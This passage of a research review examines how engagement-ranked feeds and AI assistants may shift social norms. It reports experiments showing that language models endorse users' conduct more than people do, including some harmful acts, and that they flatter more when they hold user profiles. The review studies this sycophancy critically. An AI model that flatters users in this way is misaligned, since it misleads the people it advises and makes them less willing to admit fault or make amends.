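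Giving each user equal weight solves only part of the problem. In the town where a tenth of people attack the wedding custom, it would bring the critics' share of the feed back to a tenth if everybody else posts at least sometimes. The views of people who never post would still be missing from the feed.

### When a norm looks weaker than it is

In Kuran's model of hidden dissent, people respond to how much support they expect the other side to have, even if they are wrong. Suppose only a tenth of a town openly objects to a custom, but a feed suggests that two-thirds do. Anyone who would speak against the custom once half the town did now has reason to speak, as does anyone who kept it only to avoid trouble. If enough of them act, the false impression becomes true and the custom collapses.

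The same process could overturn a good norm as easily as a cruel one. In Kellogg Insight's *Socialized by Social Media*, Brady warns that amplification can make extreme views "seem more legitimate and widely held". In the Pittsburgh experiment, learning a single fact about local votes changed how openly people gave to an anti-immigration group.

Norms that people can see one another follow should be less vulnerable to this distortion, as they are to fragmentation. For example, a woman who has been to three large weddings this summer can check her feed against what she has seen. Supporters of a norm may also rally when it seems to be under attack, which would slow its decline.

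### When a majority for change stays hidden

The distortion can run the other way. Suppose 60 per cent of a town would like the wedding custom to go, and the 40 per cent who want to keep it post six times as often. Then opponents of the custom write

60 / (60 + 40 × 6) = 20 per cent

of the posts. If half of them stop posting because they are tired of the abuse, their share falls to 11 per cent, which gives the rest more reason to stop. Brady thinks that fear of attack already keeps many people from expressing their opinions online. This is pluralistic ignorance, and a ranking formula that favours whatever provokes a reaction could maintain it without any censorship.

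Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026), in *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, model how such misperceptions can trap a society in a harmful or outdated norm. They use the difference between "tight" cultures, which have strict norms, and "loose" cultures, which have flexible ones, to explain why people often underestimate support for women's rights or climate action and why some societies change faster than others. Their model suggests that sharing accurate information is a practical remedy in loose cultures.

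Correcting people's beliefs about what others approve has worked in some cases, as it did with the men in Riyadh who learned that their neighbours supported women's right to work. In an experiment during a corruption scandal in Japan, reported in *Misperception and Accountability in Polarized Societies*, telling some voters how little tolerance others had for the scandal raised turnout and support for a challenger. But *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, a review, finds that interventions based on social norms have had small effects on drinking, smoking and sexual behaviour. It also notes that most Republicans support vaccination, though this is obscured by a vocal minority who spread the opposite view.

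Which of the two distortions a feed produces depends on who posts more and whose posts provoke more reaction, which have little to do with how many people are on each side. A town could get both distortions at once, because engagement-based ranking favours content that agrees with the user's own group. Critics of the wedding custom would see mostly other critics and conclude that the custom was nearly finished, while its defenders would see mostly other defenders and conclude that the critics were a small fringe. The critics might then break the custom before enough people were ready to follow them. This is a conjecture from the experiments on posting, and testing it would mean asking both camps, over several years, how many of their neighbours they thought were on their side.

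## Do agreeable AI assistants make people less ready to question norms?

If a woman goes on social media to share her doubts about family weddings, she will probably meet people who disagree with her, whereas an AI assistant is likely to agree with her. Sycophancy is the tendency of AI models to agree with users or flatter them more than the facts warrant. Experimenters can make an assistant more or less agreeable and see how its users respond, which offers a way to test Delacroix's claim that people need friction to reconsider how they live.

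### How often assistants side with the user

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025; final version in *Science*, March 2026) compared the replies of 11 leading language models with people's judgments. When people answered ordinary requests for advice, they endorsed what the asker had done or planned to do 39 per cent of the time. The models' rate was 48 percentage points higher. The researchers also took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where users ask strangers to judge their behaviour, choosing only posts where the community had voted that the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases. They also endorsed 47 per cent of a set of potentially harmful acts, such as lying about having sent a document.

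The news site The Decoder describes one case in which someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply said that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o called the intention to clean up commendable and the lack of bins unfortunate.

The study reports that models endorse users' actions 49 per cent more often than people do (50 per cent in the first version). This headline figure seems to be the average of the three gaps between models and people, measured in percentage points. On ordinary requests, the models' rate was more than double the human rate. But the rates count only replies that took a clear position, and a typical model took one on 885 of the 3,027 requests.

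Flattery of this kind does not always protect norms. The Reddit users upheld a rule about litter, while GPT-4o excused someone for breaking it. An assistant that sides with whoever is asking will reassure both a woman who has stopped going to family weddings and the aunt who is furious with her.

### What agreement does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them to be wrong, and read a single reply. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. Some participants received replies endorsing their conduct, and others received replies disapproving of it. The table shows the difference endorsement made on a scale from 1 to 7, with the percentage change in brackets.

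| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral wording | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

Neither the wording nor the label changed these effects significantly. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received endorsing ones. The endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, yet participants rated them 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and were more inclined to come back for advice.

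Every participant met either endorsement or disapproval, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people humbler. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering assistant with a neutral one. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. In another, 1,364 Americans either used no AI or discussed personal dilemmas with a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant 12 times over three weeks. Those with the flattering assistant were no less ready to accept that they might be mistaken than those with the neutral one.

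Flattery did lower people's satisfaction with their real-life social contact. Users of the flattering assistant rated it 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for users of the neutral one, although they spent just as much time with other people. In another experiment, participants were more likely to feel that they had already talked an issue through enough after one flattering conversation. Assistants might therefore affect norms mainly by replacing conversations between people. The men in Riyadh who talked least about women's employment also misjudged one another's views most. But the effects on satisfaction and conversation were small, and the experiments did not measure what participants thought other people approved of.

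Warning people that a chatbot may flatter them does not seem to protect them from its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with a flattering chatbot. Some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner lowered their trust in the chatbot but left them about as sure they were right and no more willing to make amends. Because every participant used a flattering chatbot, the experiment tests a remedy but does not retest the original finding.

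### Does an assistant that remembers its user flatter more?

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real chats from 38 American students for *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They had five models answer questions about personal conflicts, with and without information from each student's chats. Adding a memory profile of the student increased overly agreeable replies by 45 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent for OpenAI's GPT 4.1 Mini. The profile made no significant difference for the other two models, including OpenAI's newer GPT 5.1.

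In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) counted agreement as inappropriate only when a claim called for correction or doubt. They wrote 3,298 messages tailored to invented people and sent them to 14 models. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the supposed sender directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The rise ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

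Users' manner affected how often the models agreed with them more than their profiles did. When given no profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34 per cent of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, and with 14 per cent from those who seemed most open to it. If real assistants behave the same way, they will be least likely to challenge the people with the most rigid views.

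These tests measure what models write, and people may respond differently. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. The chatbot had summaries of earlier conversations for one group, a survey-based profile for another, and neither for the third. Personalisation did not make people feel closer to the chatbot or accept more of its impossible suggestions. After the first session, people with a personalised chatbot were less inclined to follow its advice, perhaps because its familiarity seemed intrusive.

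Repeated use had clearer effects than personalisation. By the end, participants found it more acceptable for people to seek advice, care and friendship from chatbots and to tell them intimate things. This suggests a change in norms, but the study had no comparison group without AI, and participants gave their own opinions, not their beliefs about what others expect. Both personalised groups ended up less approving of seeking advice from chatbots than the unpersonalised group, so personalisation seems to have slowed the change in views about advice.

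### Flattering advice that narrowed disagreement

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the fear of flattery by chatbots. Each of its 1,510 American participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either straight away or after chatting with a chatbot for up to four minutes. The chatbot was either an ordinary one or one instructed to be more flattering.

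The ordinary chatbot did flatter, as 62 per cent of the considerations it raised favoured the user's leaning. But the choices of people with opposite leanings moved closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, when taking the flattery at face value would have moved them further apart. The result held for both moral and non-moral decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82 per cent of whom had predicted the opposite. The more flattering chatbot, which favoured the user's leaning 77 per cent of the time, left people about as far apart as those who had no chat.

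Conlon and Schwardmann think that users learn something from the advice and allow for its bias. Suppose six in ten of an assistant's arguments usually support the user's view. A user who is used to this will treat six as neutral and five as a hint that she may be wrong. In line with this explanation, people who used AI at least weekly converged more than others.

Participants also guessed how other people had chosen, with a bonus for accuracy. The ordinary chatbot brought these guesses closer together by 0.11 standard deviations. Because norms rest partly on beliefs about other people's choices, an assistant could affect a norm without changing anyone's values. However, the more similar guesses were not necessarily more accurate.

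The results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues. More flattery reduced convergence, which suggests that it pushes people towards their existing leanings, but ordinary chatbots also supplied information that had a stronger effect in the opposite direction. Deciding how to split $3 is also much less personal than deciding whether to apologise to a sister. The evidence on what users want is mixed. In a test by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 54.6 per cent of 500 people chose to continue with a flattering assistant rather than a neutral or challenging one, but Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more flattering chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one.

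### When everyone consults the same adviser

People who become more alike after talking to an assistant may be learning from it, but they may also be absorbing its biases. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that AI models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to people, and then learn them again from those they have influenced. Eventually a population could settle on a false belief that new evidence cannot correct.

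In their formal model, *n* users and one AI model try to estimate an unknown number. Each user makes private, imprecise measurements. The AI model combines all the users' beliefs and reports the result to everyone. The users treat this report as independent evidence, although it partly consists of what they said earlier. Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI model gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each user gives to the AI model's. If one user becomes more confident by one unit, the AI model's confidence rises by λ₁, and each user's confidence then rises by λ₁λ₂. The total increase across all users is

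*n* × λ₁ × λ₂.

If this is greater than 1, confidence grows with every round, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. With 100 users, weights just over 0.1 are enough to exceed 1.

The result is less alarming if the AI model gives each user's belief less weight as the group grows, which Qiu and colleagues think is realistic. If the AI model averaged its users' beliefs, giving each a weight of 1/*n*, the condition for lock-in would become λ₂ > 1, meaning users would have to trust the AI model's belief more than their own. The mathematical model also assumes that users never talk to one another, and it covers beliefs about facts, not beliefs about what other people accept.

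Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with 100 software agents that consulted a central adviser, all run by the same small language model. On each of four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, the agents converged near one extreme. Copies of one model may well agree more readily than people do.

Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real users is mixed. They analysed 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT over a year, and measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in the users' messages. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 and rose among those using the cheaper GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, which would fit the hypothesis if each version had learned from recent users. When they followed the most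 active 1 per cent of users individually, all six of their measures pointed downwards, but only two were statistically significant. They describe the findings as early-stage evidence.

Experiments on writing give firmer evidence that assistants make people's work more alike. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Padmakumar and He had people write argumentative essays alone, with a basic language model, or with one trained on human feedback. The model trained on feedback reduced the variety of the essays. According to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), Doshi and Hauser found that a model's ideas made each story better but the stories more similar to one another. The same paper cites an analysis of 880,000 texts in which AI use made the style more uniform but left the core content unchanged.

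In a preregistered experiment on inventing metaphors, *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) found that AI help reduced the variety of a group's metaphors mainly when the AI supplied the ideas. Similarly, a woman who asks an assistant to polish her objection to a wedding custom keeps her own objection, but if she asks it what is wrong with the custom, she may get the same objection as everyone else who asks.

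### More private conversations and fewer ideas

A society could have more private conversations and fewer distinct ideas at the same time. Suppose there are ten possible arguments against a custom, and each of 100 people in a town thinks of two at random. Between them they will almost certainly come up with all ten. Now suppose each person instead asks an assistant, which gives her three arguments drawn from the same four, worded to suit her. Each person has one more argument than before, but the town as a whole has only four. Two neighbours now share 2.25 arguments on average, up from 0.4.

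The neighbours do not know that they share these arguments, because each received them in private. This is a form of epistemic fragmentation, in which people cannot tell how similar their experiences are. The arguments would help the town act together only if people began to repeat them to one another.

Personalising the arguments as well as the wording would bring back some variety between people, but each person might then change less. Qiu and colleagues argue that it only replaces one echo chamber for all users with a separate one for each. For a single user, their condition for lock-in becomes λ₁λ₂ > 1. A flattering assistant has a high λ₁, because its replies give great weight to what the user already believes. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model and calls the problem a "trust trap". An assistant that closely matches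 a user's past preferences earns her trust, so she uses it more, and its growing influence holds her to those preferences while the norms around her change.

### Assistants that change minds

An assistant can also change people's minds by challenging them. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons. GPT-4 then argued against those reasons over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. Tailoring helped here, because a leaflet could not have answered each person's own reasons. But the researchers had instructed the model to disagree, and an ordinary assistant seldom does so unprompted.

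Tailoring an argument to its audience may not, by itself, make it much more persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues report that in Hackenburg and colleagues' study of political persuasion, tailoring arguments to people's demographic traits or existing attitudes had a small effect compared with the choice of training method or rhetorical strategy. However, *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites an experiment in which GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive than human debaters when it could personalise its arguments.

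AI can also mediate between people. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reports an experiment in which small groups in Britain wrote down their opinions on divisive questions such as immigration. A language model drafted statements for the whole group. The members ranked and criticised the drafts, and the model revised the top-ranked one. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

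Mediation has an advantage over private persuasion in changing norms because everyone in the group reads the same statement and knows that the others have read it and responded to it. In this respect it resembles the loudspeaker in San Bartolomé Quialana. But a statement that most members can accept may be cautious, and campaigners with few allies would have little influence over its wording.

### From one user to a norm

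None of these experiments measured whether people became less ready to question a social norm. The closest measures are Conlon and Schwardmann's question about other people's choices and Akbulut and colleagues' questions about what is acceptable to ask of a chatbot. Researchers could test this more fully by surveying users over many months about what they think their neighbours do and expect them to do.

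As with feeds, studies of separate users don't show how individual effects combine. In the letters that Cheng and colleagues collected, a quarter of people made no apology after a disapproving reply, and half made none after an endorsing one. Suppose that both sides of a quarrel consulted an assistant and wrote their letters independently. The chance that neither would apologise would be 0.25², or about 6 per cent, with the disapproving assistant and 0.5², or 25 per cent, with the endorsing one. The endorsing assistant would double one person's chance of not apologising but quadruple the chance that neither person apologised.

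It is unclear how such stalemates would affect a norm. Reassurance from an assistant might give the first few people the confidence to defy a custom. It might also make their relatives more certain that punishing them is right, which would make it riskier for others to follow.

An experiment could recruit families that disagree about a custom and randomly assign whether the custom's critics, its defenders, both or neither get a flattering assistant. Researchers would record for at least a year who kept the custom, who spoke against it, and what each relative believed the others thought. Giving some families a mediating assistant whose replies the whole family could read would help separate the effect of the advice from the effect of its privacy.
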